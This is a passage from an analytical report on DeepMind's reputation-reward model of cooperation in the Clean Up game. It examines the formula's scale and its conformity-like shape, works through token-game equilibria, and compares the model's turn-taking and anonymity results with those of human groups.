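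The groups changed and the records reset to zero after every episode, so no agent could carry a good reputation into its next group. Within an episode, agents could in principle respond to one another's records, for example by ticketing agents with low ones. After training, the researchers froze the networks and tested them, so during the test the reputation reward affected behaviour only through the habits it had helped to form.

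### What the model assumes

McKee and colleagues state five assumptions:

1. Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards together motivate behaviour.
2. People encode reputation as an intrinsic reward.
3. This reward stands mainly for a dislike of ranking below one's peers in reputation and, to a lesser extent, for a dislike of being exploited by them.
4. All group members know which actions affect reputation and in which direction, and this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone also knows that the others know it.
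5. Cooperation plays out over several timescales, and the motive for reputation can operate within minutes.

In 2025 Hughes and colleagues kept the formula but left out the second assumption, explaining that they had updated the description to fit their more recent understanding of how best to interpret the model.

The fourth assumption is important because it spares the agents from having to discover that cleaning is praiseworthy in Clean Up. The researchers decided that the record would count cleaning. If it had counted steps spent in a corner of the map, the same formula would have penalised agents for spending less time in the corner than their peers. The model can therefore help explain how a group comes to follow a standard that everyone already accepts, but not how the group arrives at that standard.

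Hughes and colleagues name this as a limitation. As a possible remedy, they point to a 2023 model by Vinitsky and others in which agents punish whatever most of the group disapproves of, and norms grow through a bandwagon effect. They acknowledge that this process could also produce arbitrary norms, and suggest combining it with competition between groups so that norms that make a group worse off die out.

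Other researchers have tried to let agents work out reputations for themselves. In 2025 Ren, Yao and colleagues observed that existing methods typically assign reputations by predefined norms, which leaves open how agents with private opinions could come to agree. They proposed a method in which reputations develop from the bottom up. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) argues more directly that treating reputation as an intrinsic reward limits agents' ability to generalise and adapt. Its method, COOPER, uses the game's own rewards to learn both the rules for judging others and how to act on those judgements. The criticism applies to the DeepMind model, since anyone who moved its agents to a different game would have to decide again what the record should count. It is a weaker objection to the model as an account of human players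 who already know what their group expects.

### How large the penalty is

Hughes and colleagues write that, by the end of training, the reputation reward is always small compared with the extrinsic reward. They conclude that it works by "nudging the learning dynamics", so that the population tries new behaviour and discovers cleaning, rather than by acting as a pure taste for altruism.

The evidence is a chart of the average rewards per episode and a statistical test comparing the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards of 120 agents over seven episodes, or 840 pairs in each condition. The intrinsic reward was significantly lower, with t = 67.8 in the anonymous condition and t = 103.6 in the identifiable one. But the intrinsic reward can never be above zero, and the agents earned positive extrinsic rewards by collecting apples, so the intrinsic reward would be lower whether the penalty was 1 point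 per episode or 10,000. To support the claim, the test would have had to compare the absolute values of the two rewards.

The t values also don't show the size of the penalty, because each is the average difference divided by a measure of its uncertainty, and neither paper reports that measure. Neither paper states the average intrinsic reward in its text either, so the claim about size depends entirely on the chart.

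The published averages allow a rough check. In the identifiable condition, groups of agents earned 604 points and cleaned for 422 steps per 1,000-step episode, or about 121 points and 84 cleaning steps per agent. Each agent therefore earned about 0.12 points per step, and its contribution record averaged about 2.8.

The penalty depends on how far the agents' records spread around the group average. The distances below the average always add up to the same total as the distances above it, so with the middle weights the group loses 2.7 + 0.18 = 2.88 points for each unit of total shortfall. The penalty would equal the apple income if the shortfall, averaged over all five agents, were about 0.04 units. But if all records are equal and one agent cleans for a single step, the other four each fall 0.2 units below the average, an average shortfall of 0.16 across the five. To keep the penalty from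 exceeding the apple income, the agents would have to keep their records almost identical throughout the episode.

The table applies the printed formula to two simple cleaning schedules, each with 84 cleaning steps per agent. In the first, the agents take turns as evenly as possible, one step at a time, which is unrealistic because they need time to walk to the river. In the second, they take turns cleaning for 20 steps in a row. The last column shows the result if the record is multiplied by 0.03, so that an agent that always cleans has a record of 1 instead of 33.

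| Schedule | Apple income per agent | Penalty by the printed formula | Penalty with a rescaled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of one step | 121 | about 350 | about 11 |
| Turns of 20 steps | 121 | about 4,400 | about 130 |

The printed formula gives a penalty of about three times the apple income in the first case and about 36 times in the second. The agents could avoid the penalty if they all cleaned on the same steps, but that is hard to reconcile with the turn-taking that both papers report. If the intrinsic reward was much smaller than the extrinsic reward, the agents probably did not learn from the formula as printed.

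Rescaling the record is one plausible explanation, since researchers often define running averages this way. It would make the penalty small if the agents took very short turns, but not if they stayed at the river for 20 steps at a time. The researchers may instead have multiplied the intrinsic term by a constant before adding it to the reward from apples. Neither paper mentions any scaling. The 2025 paper's code statement covers only the Clean Up game, so readers can't use it to check how the agents' reward was calculated.

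The missing scale matters for interpreting the weights. By the printed formula, an agent that is well behind its group avoids losing 2.16 points on the step when it cleans, and smaller amounts afterwards as the record fades. With the discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 54 points if the agent stays below the average and the others do not change their behaviour. A single step of cleaning would then be worth nearly half of what an agent earns from apples in an episode. With the rescaled record, the same step would be worth about 1.6 points, or one to two apples.

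### Whether it only nudges learning

Even if the penalty was small at the end of training, it may still have kept the agents cleaning. Agents may lose few points because they go back to the river before they fall far behind, just as drivers may pay little in fines for using a bus lane because the fine keeps them out of it. The incentive depends on how much the agents would have lost by stopping, which the average penalty does not measure.

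Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training the agents as before, then removing the reputation reward and letting them continue to learn from apples alone. If the agents kept cleaning at the same rate, the reputation reward would only have helped them discover a pattern that apples could sustain. If cleaning declined, the reputation reward would have been maintaining the pattern. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Freezing the networks before the final test doesn't answer the question, because frozen agents cannot unlearn anything.

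The answer would also affect what the model implies about people. If the reward only nudges learning, a concern for reputation helps a group find a good arrangement and matters little afterwards. If the reward sustains the arrangement, people keep cleaning because they would feel bad about falling behind. The human data offer little support for a long period of discovery. Hughes and colleagues found no significant change in group scores between the first and last episodes of each condition, although each comparison involved only 12 groups and could have missed a moderate change.

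Reputation could also influence learning without being a reward. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) presents a model in which reputation determines how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn. Cooperation increases there without any direct incentive to cooperate. In the DeepMind model, the learning rule is the same whatever an agent's reputation, and the records affect an agent only through what it observes and the points it loses.

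## What the reward favours: matching the group, not outdoing it

Whatever the size of the penalty, the reputation reward is zero when an agent's record equals the group average and negative otherwise. The most generous member of the group therefore does slightly worse than an average member, even before counting the apples it gave up.

This fits poorly with competitive altruism, the idea the reward is named after. Hughes and colleagues write that agents prefer a higher reputation than others in their group, but an agent with that preference would gain by moving from the average to first place. They also say, more modestly, that the implementation motivates agents to contribute at least as much as the group's mean. That is accurate, apart from the small penalty above the mean, but it means keeping up with others rather than competing with them.

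Economists model the desire for status and the desire to conform separately. Akerlof's *Social Distance and Social Decisions* (1997) discusses earlier models of both. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models in which people care how their spending ranks against their peers'. In the envy-pride models, people dislike falling below others and like rising above them. In the conformity model, they dislike any departure from the average, though they may dislike falling below it more. By this classification, the reputation reward is a conformity model with linear penalties instead of curved ones.

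### The reward in the token game

The linear public goods game shows how such a reward affects a group. The calculations in this section are original to this report. Four players have 20 tokens each, the multiplier is 1.6, and each player's total reward is their payoff plus the reputation reward. The symbol c now stands for the tokens a player contributes, and c̄ for the average contribution of all four players.

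Each extra token costs its contributor a net 0.6, as before. If the player is below the average, it also narrows the gap by 0.75, because it raises the group average by a quarter of a token. The smaller gap saves 0.75α. Contributing therefore pays if 0.75α is greater than 0.6, or α is greater than 0.8. For any group size n and multiplier M, the condition is

α > (1 − M/n) × n/(n − 1)

If the average leaves out the player's own contribution, the gap narrows by a whole token and the threshold falls to 0.6.

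Once a player gives more than the average, each extra token lowers their payoff by 0.6 and adds 0.75β to the penalty, so giving more always reduces their reward. A player with α above 0.8 does best by giving exactly what the other three give on average. The table shows the result when the others give 10 tokens each, α is 2.7 and β is 0.18.

| Player's contribution | Payoff in tokens | Reputation reward | Total |
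|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | −20.25 | 11.75 |
| 10 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | −1.35 | 18.65 |

These weights are only an illustration. In Clean Up, the weights convert cleaning records into points, so a weight of 2.7 may not be as strong there as it is here.

If all four players have an α above 0.8, every common level of contribution is an equilibrium. Whether they each give 20 tokens, 7 or none, no player can do better by changing their contribution alone. Unequal contributions don't last, because the highest contributor gives more than the others' average and would do better by giving less. The players earn far more at a high common level than at a low one, but the reputation reward is zero at both.

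A single player who cares too little about falling behind is enough to undo cooperation. Suppose all four players are giving 20 tokens, and one with an α below 0.8 drops to zero. If the other three each match the others' average from the previous round, they give 13.3 tokens, then 8.9, then 5.9, and about a third of a token after ten rounds. The only equilibrium is for everyone to give zero, however strongly the other three dislike falling behind. If one person in five cared that little, 59 percent of randomly formed groups of four would include at least one such player.

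The reward can also raise contributions, because matching players move towards the level set by the least responsive members. One player who always gives 20 tokens draws three matching players up to 20. If the group has one such giver and one free rider, the other two players settle at 10.

Bramoullé and Ghiglino (2024), in *Status Consumption in Networks*, prove a similar result for spending on status goods. People in their model compare their spending with the average among their neighbours in a social network, and falling below it hurts more than rising above it pleases. If this difference is large enough relative to income inequality, everyone spends the same amount on status, even though they would enjoy being above the average, and any common amount within a range can be an equilibrium. Status spending is wasteful in this model, so people are better off when the common amount is low,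 whereas players of the public goods game are better off when the common contribution is high.

### What would produce a race

Competitive altruism predicts that people will try to give more than one another. The table lists several small changes to the formula, made to see what would produce this behaviour in the token game. α stays at 2.7 unless the change replaces the whole penalty. The second column shows a player's best contribution when the other three give 10 tokens each.

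| Version of the reward | Best contribution | Common levels that last |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, β = 0.18 | 10 | Any |
| No penalty above the average, β = 0 | 10 | Any |
| Bonus of 0.5 per token above the average | 10 | Any |
| Bonus of 1 per token above the average | 20 | Only 20 |
| Squared distance from the average, times 0.1 | 4.7 | Only 0 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 for the lowest contributor | 11 | Only 20 |

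Removing the getting-ahead penalty doesn't change the outcome, because an extra token above the average still costs 0.6 and earns no reward. Adding a small bonus for exceeding the average doesn't change it either. Players gain by giving more, whatever the others do, only if the bonus exceeds 0.8 per token. Everyone then gives 20, the escalation that competitive altruism predicts, although nobody exceeds the average or collects the bonus. A taste for outdoing others can therefore exist without showing in behaviour. In this game, players with a bonus of 0.5 would act exactly like players with the printed penalty.

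Replacing the sharp corner in the formula with a squared penalty changes the outcome. A squared penalty is almost flat close to the average, so a player can save tokens by giving slightly less than average and incur almost no penalty. With the weight in the table, each player would like to be 4 tokens below the group average. They can't all be below it, so contributions fall to zero. Freer and colleagues derive the same unravelling for their conformity model, which also has a squared penalty.

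In the last row, the lowest contributor loses 20 points, with ties broken by chance. When everyone gives 10 tokens, each player has a one in four chance of the penalty, an expected loss of 5 points. Giving one more token lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 points but removes the risk, so the players keep overtaking one another until they all give 20 tokens. A player who then dropped to zero would gain 12 points but raise their expected penalty by 15. An aversion to a lower reputation than one's peers could thus produce a race if it depended on rank. The DeepMind formula instead uses distance from an average, and an agent that has caught up gains nothing by moving ahead.

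### Models and experiments that reward status directly

Published models of status differ in whether they reward coming out ahead. In *Competition for status acquisition in public good games* (Munoz-Garcia, 2011), a donor's status is their own contribution minus the other donor's. Donors give more than in models without status, and they give more when they value status more. Under certain conditions, a donor also gives more when the other donor values status more, a competitive response that the reputation reward lacks. In *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game* (2018), simulated players decide how to divide money with others and try to increase their status relative to those around them.

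The model in *Social Status in Networks* (Immorlica, Kranton and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the version with β set to zero. People lose utility when their neighbours make more effort than they do, but gain no status from exceeding their neighbours' effort. Like the reputation reward, the model allows several equilibria. For a group of k people who all know one another, *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) gives the highest equilibrium effort as b + (k − 1)δ, where b is their private benefit from effort and δ is the strength of the status concern. Larger groups can sustain more effort because the pressure from each peer adds up. The DeepMind formula removes most of this effect by averaging.

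A tougher standard doesn't always produce more effort. López-Pintado and Meléndez-Jiménez (2021) model people who gain extra utility from exceeding a threshold that depends on their peers' results. They find that societies with a lower threshold produce more in total.

Experiments with real prizes show that competition for rank can raise contributions. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka (2017) gave higher contributors a larger share of the public good, and the median contribution was the full endowment throughout the game. *Competition among public good providers for donor rewards* compared contests in which outside donors rewarded people who had provided a public good. One contest gave the whole reward to the highest contributor, and another excluded only the lowest. Both raised contributions compared with no reward, and by the end their effects were similar. This agrees with the last row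 of the table, where avoiding last place is enough to start a race. But participants competed for money, so the results don't show that people value rank for its own sake.

Van Vugt and Hardy address that question more directly in *Cooperation through competition*. They used games in which the group receives the public good only if contributions reach a set target. People gave more in public than in private even when the good was already secure or out of reach, so they cared about more than whether the gift would help. Either a wish to outdo others or a wish to match them would explain this. In the token game with a multiplier of 0.8, each token contributed reduces the group's total, yet players with an α above 1.07 would still match one another's gifts.

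Freer and colleagues tested their models with 224 people at the University of Essex. Participants earned tokens in a simple computer task and could spend them on "decals", digital pictures that had no monetary value and disappeared at the end of each round. They played in fixed groups of four and saw how much the others had bought. In the last five rounds, they could revise their purchase after seeing the others' choices.

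Only about a third of buyers bought just one more decal than the next person down, as people should have if rank had been the motive, and revising their purchases didn't make this more common. People bought roughly one more decal for each additional decal their peers bought on average, as a matching motive would predict. However, about half of those who bought any decals bought fewer than their peers' average, and the differences between buyers did not shrink over time. People also bought less when their peers' purchases were more spread out around the same average, which a formula based only on the average cannot explain.

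The best-fitting model compares each person with every peer separately, and each additional decal counts for less as the gap widens. Being ahead of a peer is pleasant in that model, so the experiment is some evidence against a reward that is never positive. However, the purchases in the experiment helped nobody, and the paper is a preliminary version.

### How a group could still settle on a high level

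The equilibria of the token game do not carry over directly to Clean Up. A lone cleaner there collects more apples than a member of a group in which everyone defects, so zero cleaning is not stable and an indifferent member can't reduce the group's cleaning to zero. However, this doesn't determine how much cleaning above zero a group will settle on. Matching could even keep a group cleaning too much. Five agents who never left the river would have equal records and incur no penalty, but they would collect no apples.

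Learning may also determine which of the many equilibria a group reaches. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it tends to be the one that is easiest to learn. They use this to explain why groups take turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, but it could equally explain how much they clean.

The token game gives this reply some support. Suppose the players vary their contributions at random around a common level, with half below the average at any moment. With the weights used above, a player below the average gains 1.425 points in total by giving one more token, while a player above it gains 0.735 points by giving one less. If players adjust in proportion to what they can gain, those below increase their contributions almost twice as fast as those above reduce theirs, so the average rises. If this repeats often enough, the group reaches full contribution even though no player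 is trying to get ahead.

Random variation raises the group's average contribution only if α exceeds β by more than 1.6. With an α of 1.2 and the same β, matching would still be worthwhile, but random variation would gradually lower the group's contributions to zero. The large difference between the two weights could therefore explain why the reward works in Clean Up, but nobody can tell from the published weights alone, because the scale of the penalty is unclear. Random variation would also not raise contributions in a group with one indifferent member, whose low contributions would hold the average down and leave the other three above it.

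### A comparison without an audience

The reputation reward depends on only two numbers, the agent's own record and what McKee and colleagues call an "estimated or observed average" for the group, so nobody has to hold an opinion of the agent, as reputation normally requires. An agent that could see everyone else's record would receive the same penalty whether or not anyone could see its own. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, by contrast, the image motive disappears when nobody can see the contribution.

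Being seen can still affect an agent indirectly if others ticket it for a low record, but a ticket reduces its extrinsic reward. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ren and colleagues give other agents a more direct role. Agents assign reputations to one another, and these reputations change the rewards from which they learn.

In the decal experiment, all participants saw their peers' purchases, but in half of the sessions they also saw the buyers' usernames. People responded to their peers' average in both versions, so comparison can influence behaviour even when buyers are not named. Showing usernames raised purchases by about 0.9 decals per round in the first ten rounds, which was not statistically significant, but purchases held up better over time with usernames. The reputation reward resembles the version without usernames,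 which Freer and colleagues associate with self-image. They link the other version to social image, which is closer to what people usually mean by reputation.

In the human version of Clean Up, anonymous participants could not see the others' contribution records, and the others could not see theirs. They also reported less concern about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 1.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.03 when they were identifiable. For the agents, anonymity limited only what each one learned about the others.

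The two DeepMind papers describe this restriction differently. McKee and colleagues write that an agent received no information about what others did more than nine squares away. If the missing steps counted as no cleaning, the agent would underestimate the group average and have less incentive to clean. Hughes and colleagues write instead that substantial noise corrupted the information.

Noise alone could have the opposite effect. In the token game, a player who is unsure of the average risks a large penalty by giving too little and a small one by giving too much. With weights of 2.7 and 0.18, the player does best to give an amount that the others' average has only a 34 percent chance of exceeding. If the player's estimate is typically off by about 5 tokens in either direction, that means giving about 2 tokens more than the estimate. When everyone does this, contributions rise. Yet the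 anonymous agents cleaned less than the identifiable ones. If noise was the cause, it probably worked by making the penalty harder to learn from, because the penalty would fluctuate for reasons unrelated to an agent's actions.

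## The test against human groups in Clean Up

The fall in cleaning among anonymous agents matters to the argument because people also cleaned less when they were anonymous. Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind had 120 people play Clean Up with and without visible identities, and compared them with agents trained on the reputation reward. They say they varied identifiability because an experimenter can switch it on and off within an hour, which is hard to do with a personality trait or an inner drive.

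### The human experiment

The participants came from the psychology department's volunteer pool at University College London and were 21.5 years old on average. Each laboratory session had ten participants, enough for two groups of five. One participant's computer failed during a session, so the researchers dropped that session from the analysis and ran another, for a total of 24 complete groups.

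Each participant first worked alone through six tutorials on moving, collecting apples, cleaning and ticketing. The tutorials called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting environmental concerns. Each group then played 14 episodes, seven in the identifiable condition and seven in the anonymous one. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either.

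Participants received £15 for taking part, plus a bonus of half a penny per point, up to £30. They earned £30.85 on average, so about half their pay depended on their score. They knew the payment rules but not the exact length of an episode.

In the identifiable condition, each player's avatar had its own colour, with no name or face shown, and five coloured bars showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, participants saw their own avatar in blue and the other four in the same lavender, and had a bar only for their own cleaning. They could see a lavender avatar cleaning, but could not tell whether it was the one that had cleaned a minute earlier.

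For the agents' test, the researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, divided each population at random into 24 groups, and recorded seven episodes per group. Each agent therefore experienced only one condition, whereas the human participants played with both displays.

### How people and agents changed

The table gives the averages per group and episode. The last three rows measure how groups organised their cleaning.

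| Measure | Humans, identifiable | Humans, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Consistency over time | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Anonymity changed every measure in the same direction for people and agents, but the changes were larger for agents. Cleaning fell by 15 percent among people and 29 percent among agents, and points fell by 20 and 44 percent.

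The cleaning totals of 396 and 422 are not on the same scale, so the fair comparison is between the changes in cleaning within each group. Human episodes had twice as many steps, the pollution settings differed, and the game accepted at most one action from a person every tenth of a second. Identifiable people cleaned on 4 percent of the steps available to the five players, and identifiable agents cleaned on 8 percent.

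All the human differences in the table were statistically significant. The main tests accounted for each group's average level but otherwise treated the 336 episodes as independent, so they did not allow for the possibility that some groups respond to anonymity more than others. The difference in cleaning is so large that it would very probably remain significant in a stricter test based on 24 group averages. The difference in turn taking has a smaller margin, with an F statistic of 29 compared with 199 for cleaning.

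The agents' results have a different weakness. All 120 agents in a condition learned together, so each condition amounts to one training run. The very high F statistic for their cleaning (1,091) shows that groups drawn from the same population behaved alike, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained a new population.

### Whether anonymity destroyed cooperation

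In this game, anonymous groups of people did 85 percent as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80 percent as many points. The difference was 49 points per person in each episode, or about 25 pence. Hughes and colleagues write that "anonymity destroys cooperation" for both people and agents, which is too strong for people.

In groups made up entirely of "defectors", people who each cleaned for fewer than 76 steps, members collected about 110 apples each, or 548 per group. By comparison, the average anonymous group earned 982 points, even after any losses from tickets.

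The cut-off of 76 steps may also make the change look larger than it was. The average participant cleaned for 79 steps when identifiable and 67 when anonymous, so a drop of 12 steps was enough to change their classification from cooperator to defector.

The phrase is closer to the truth if cooperation means only the cleaning that players do beyond their own self-interest, since Clean Up gives even selfish players some reason to clean. If a selfish group would clean for 300 steps, to take an invented figure, then identifiable groups did 96 extra steps and anonymous groups only 37, so anonymity removed more than half of the extra. The experiment had no condition that measured how much people would clean out of self-interest alone, so nobody can tell how much of the cooperative part anonymity actually removed.

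### How the model simulates anonymity

The researchers degraded the agents' information about other players' contributions instead of deleting those players' bars, because the agents' networks need the same number of inputs in both conditions. Each agent's reputation reward is calculated from the same contribution records, so this changed what the agent was rewarded for as well as what it could observe.

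McKee and colleagues applied their nine-square limit to the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, so the visible area is a 19-by-19 square centred on the agent. The map is 23 squares long, so an agent in the middle would miss little, but one at either end would see only ten of those 23 squares.

This rule could let a free rider escape the penalty by staying far from the river. Suppose two agents at the river each have a record of 20 and the other three, in the orchard, have records of zero. With full information, the group average is 8, and by the printed formula an idle agent with the middle weight loses 21.6 points per step. If that agent is too far away to see any of the cleaning, and the missing steps count as zero, it calculates an average of zero and loses nothing.

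Hughes and colleagues describe noise instead of a limited range, but do not give its size or distribution. They are also inconsistent about the identifiable condition. In their main text, agents receive the records of all the other players, while the supplement mentions only the records of those currently in view. Both papers report identical results from the same experiment, so their different descriptions refer to the same procedure. Gaps in what an agent can see might loosely count as noise, but the 2025 text doesn't make that connection.

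How strongly the match with people counts as evidence depends on which description is right. Under the nine-square rule, agents lose part of their incentive to clean, so a fall in cleaning is almost certain. Random noise around the true records wouldn't necessarily reduce cleaning, and in the token game it could even raise contributions, so a fall would be a more surprising prediction. In either case, the size of the fall depends on how much the researchers chose to degrade the information. A range of 22 squares would have covered the whole map and made the conditions identical, so the human figure of 15 percent can't confirm or refute the 29 percent drop as a prediction.

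Both papers justify the procedure by analogy with human attention, since people in the anonymous condition could still follow nearby players for short periods. But people adjusted to the new display within minutes, whereas the anonymous agents trained with degraded information for 100 million steps. Testing agents trained in the identifiable condition with the anonymous inputs would match the human design. Without further training, however, these agents might keep cleaning only because they had been trained to, or their behaviour might break down because the inputs were unfamiliar.

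### Turn taking

The amount of cleaning is a weak test of the model because the researchers designed the reward to increase it. They did not build in a way of sharing the work. Players could take turns cleaning the river or divide it into territories. If agents and people independently arrived at the same arrangement, that would be better evidence that the model captures something about human groups.

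To measure turn taking, the researchers listed the players in the order they entered the river. They gave each entry a value based on how many turns other players had taken since that player's last one. The value was 1 for no turns, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three, and 0 for four or more. The score is 1 minus the average value, so it is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate in a fixed order.

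The papers don't report the score a group would get without any coordination, but it is easy to calculate from the definition. The table gives the scores for a long series of turns.

| Who enters the river | Turn-taking score |
|---|---|
| One player every time | 0 |
| Two players alternating | 0.25 |
| Four players in random order | 0.51 |
| Five players in random order | 0.59 |
| Five players in random order, never the same one twice running | 0.68 |
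| Five players in a fixed rotation | 1 |

The human scores of 0.58 and 0.62 are on either side of the score for five players entering at random, so they are no evidence that people agreed on or followed a rotation. Identifiable agents, at 0.75, did rotate more than chance would produce. The average human score is equally compatible with five people going to the river whenever they chose, although Hughes and colleagues conclude that both humans and agents solved the game by taking turns.

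The score also rises when more players take part. If one member of a group stays in the orchard and the other four go to the river at random, the score is 0.51. If the fifth also goes at random, it is 0.59. The human increase of 0.04 could therefore mean that identifiability brought reluctant cleaners to the river, without changing how the group coordinated. That would still be consistent with the reputation reward, which puts the most pressure on the members who clean least.

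The researchers' second measure of timing, consistency, compares the amount of cleaning across ten periods of an episode. It equals 1 if the group cleans the same amount in every period. Groups scored 0.85 when people were identifiable and 0.84 when they were anonymous. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0019) but very small.

### Territories

The territoriality score comes from a measure that ecologists use to compare the species living in different places. For each river square that anyone visited, the researchers counted how many of the five players had been there. They divided the number of players who visited the river at all by the average count per square, and then scaled the result so that the maximum was 1. As long as players visited at least as many squares as there were visitors, this simplifies to

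territoriality = 1 / (average number of players who visited each square)

The human scores of 0.36 and 0.42 therefore mean that roughly 2.8 players visited a typical square in the identifiable condition and 2.4 in the anonymous condition. For agents, the corresponding numbers were about 2.4 and 1.7. Both papers state that a score of 0 means identical territories, but five players who all visited every square would score 0.2.

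A group can get the maximum territoriality score of 1 without anyone having a territory, because if one player does all the cleaning, every square has only one visitor. The score also falls when players spend longer at the river, because each covers more squares. Identifiable groups cleaned more, so some of the fall in their territoriality would have happened even if nobody had changed where they preferred to clean. Still, the measure does show that neither people nor agents responded to identifiability by dividing up the river more strictly.

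### Whether coordination explains the higher scores

Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more points. Across the 24 human groups, a 0.1 increase in turn taking was associated with about 378 more points per episode, though the confidence interval was wide (162 to 595). For agents, the same increase was associated with 103 more points.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two conditions passes through an intermediate variable. They estimated that turn taking accounted for 71 of the 245 points (29 percent) that people gained from being identifiable, and for 124 of the 265 points (47 percent) that agents gained.

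These shares have a causal meaning only if nothing else raised both turn taking and points. The amount of cleaning may well have raised both, since a group that sends all five members to the river will probably clean more as well as score higher on turn taking. Identifiable participants cleaned for about 12 steps more on average. Each extra step in a group's average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per member, so the additional cleaning would correspond to about 218 extra apples for the group, most of the 245-point gain. This estimate is also a correlation, and better-coordinated groups may get more apples from the same cleaning. Still, the gain looks much like what any group would get by cleaning more, and the 29 percent probably includes some of that effect.

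### Why turn taking might be easier to learn

When several arrangements would work, people often settle on the one that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Game theorists have had trouble defining what makes an option stand out, and Hughes and colleagues propose that an option can stand out because it is easy to learn.

In Clean Up, pollution reliably builds up and apples become scarce soon after a cleaner leaves the river, so a player in the orchard who sees this happen can learn to go and clean when a cleaner leaves. Territories are harder to discover by accident. An agent moving at random is unlikely to stay within one small stretch of river, and five agents are even less likely to keep to five separate stretches at the same time. People do not start by moving at random, but many video games have taught them to explore the whole map, so they may not discover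 territories by accident either.

This explanation accounts for why players would prefer taking turns to keeping separate territories, but not for why identifiability has an effect. A player can see somebody leave the river without knowing who it is, so the cue works equally well when all the avatars are lavender.

The reward formula offers another explanation for why the agents rotate between the river and the orchard. An agent's contribution record halves in 23 steps, so an agent that returns to the orchard soon falls behind those still at the river and starts to lose points. An agent that has cleaned for a while is above the average and loses little by leaving. These pressures would produce rotation even if it were hard to discover. To compare the two explanations, the researchers could train agents with a record that fades much more slowly. Rotation should weaken if it depends on the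 fading record, and persist if it is the easiest pattern to learn.

Human groups changed how they coordinated as they gained experience. Their turn-taking and territoriality scores differed significantly between the first seven episodes and the last seven, whichever condition came first. The amount they cleaned did not change significantly (p = 0.62), and the change in points fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

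### What the display changed besides reputation

The comparison between conditions cannot isolate a concern for reputation, because the identifiable display gave people several other reasons to clean.

Tickets are perhaps the most important. A ticket took 40 points from its target, nearly as much as the average person lost in a whole anonymous episode. With colours and bars, players could see who had cleaned least and ticket that person. In the anonymous condition, they could ticket an avatar they had just seen idling in the orchard, but it might have been the group's best cleaner taking a break. A player who didn't care about others' opinions could therefore have cleaned more to avoid being ticketed. The papers compare cleaning, points and coordination between conditions, but not how often people ticketed one another.

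The bars also showed participants how much everyone else was contributing. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, which is called conditional cooperation. They need to know what others are doing, even if they don't care whether anyone sees their own contributions. Anonymous participants could only guess how much others were contributing from the avatars in view.

A purely selfish player would also have found the display useful. Such a player gains from cleaning when nobody else will, so it helps to know whether someone is already on the way to the river and who has not been for a while. Without that information, two players may make the trip when one would have been enough, or each may wait for the other.

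Finally, five moving bars draw attention to cleaning and may suggest that the researchers consider it important. After the experiment, 94 percent of participants said they had paid attention to the display with five bars, compared with 33 percent for the display with only their own bar. This greater attention may explain some of the extra cleaning.

Researchers could separate these influences by changing one feature at a time. Removing the tickets would show how much depends on punishment. Showing only the group's average in a single bar would allow conditional cooperation without exposing anyone. The most direct test of reputation would be a one-way display. Some participants would see everyone else's records while their own stayed hidden, and others would have visible records but see nobody else's. If people clean because others are watching, the participants with visible records should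 clean more. The reputation reward implies that those who see the others' records should clean more, because an agent is penalised for what it knows about the others, whether or not they know anything about it.

The questionnaire offers some evidence that people cared about being seen. Hughes and colleagues found that players' concern about the others' opinions averaged 4.03 on the seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

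This confirms that the display affected participants' concern as intended. But 4.03 is very close to the middle of the scale, and with a standard deviation of 1.81, many participants must have felt little concern even when identifiable. They also answered both questions at the end, when the purpose of the comparison may have been easy to guess. The difference also does not show that concern led to cleaning, since people may worry about others' opinions and still clean mainly to avoid tickets. It would help to know whether cleaning rose most among the people whose concern rose most. Nor can the item distinguish people who feared looking worse than the others, the motive built into the reputation reward, from people who hoped to look better.

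### Two interpretations of the same data

The 2025 paper reinterprets the experiment rather than replicating it. Hughes and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 6 June 2025, with a note that it overlaps substantially with the earlier text. In February 2026, its public record listed only that version and no journal publication. Its nine authors state that the interpretation is their own and differs from the original one. Kevin McKee, who was first author on the original paper, is not among them.

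Most of the changes concern how the model is interpreted. The original abstract describes the motivation for reputation as the catalyst for turn taking, while the 2025 paper puts more weight on how easy turn taking is to learn. The later paper also presents its main contribution as two "stylized facts", meaning regularities that any good model of behaviour in this setting should reproduce. The first is that people cooperate when they can identify one another and track contributions, and the second is that anonymity destroys that cooperation. Human cleaning fell only modestly under anonymity, so it would be safer to say that anonymity reduces cooperation. In future comparisons, a model in which anonymous agents stopped cleaning altogether would fit the published wording better than it fits the human data.

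Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation necessarily underlies human cooperation in Clean Up, and they accept that models with other mechanisms might reproduce the same two facts. But their caption to the human results makes a stronger claim, that the intrinsic motivation for reputation "substantially alters the behavior of human groups". The experiment varied what people saw on the screen, not what motivated them.

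They add that no other learning model has yet reproduced both facts, and they expect the existing alternatives to fail because the agents in those models cooperate without tracking individuals.

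## Inequity aversion: the same shape applied to payoffs

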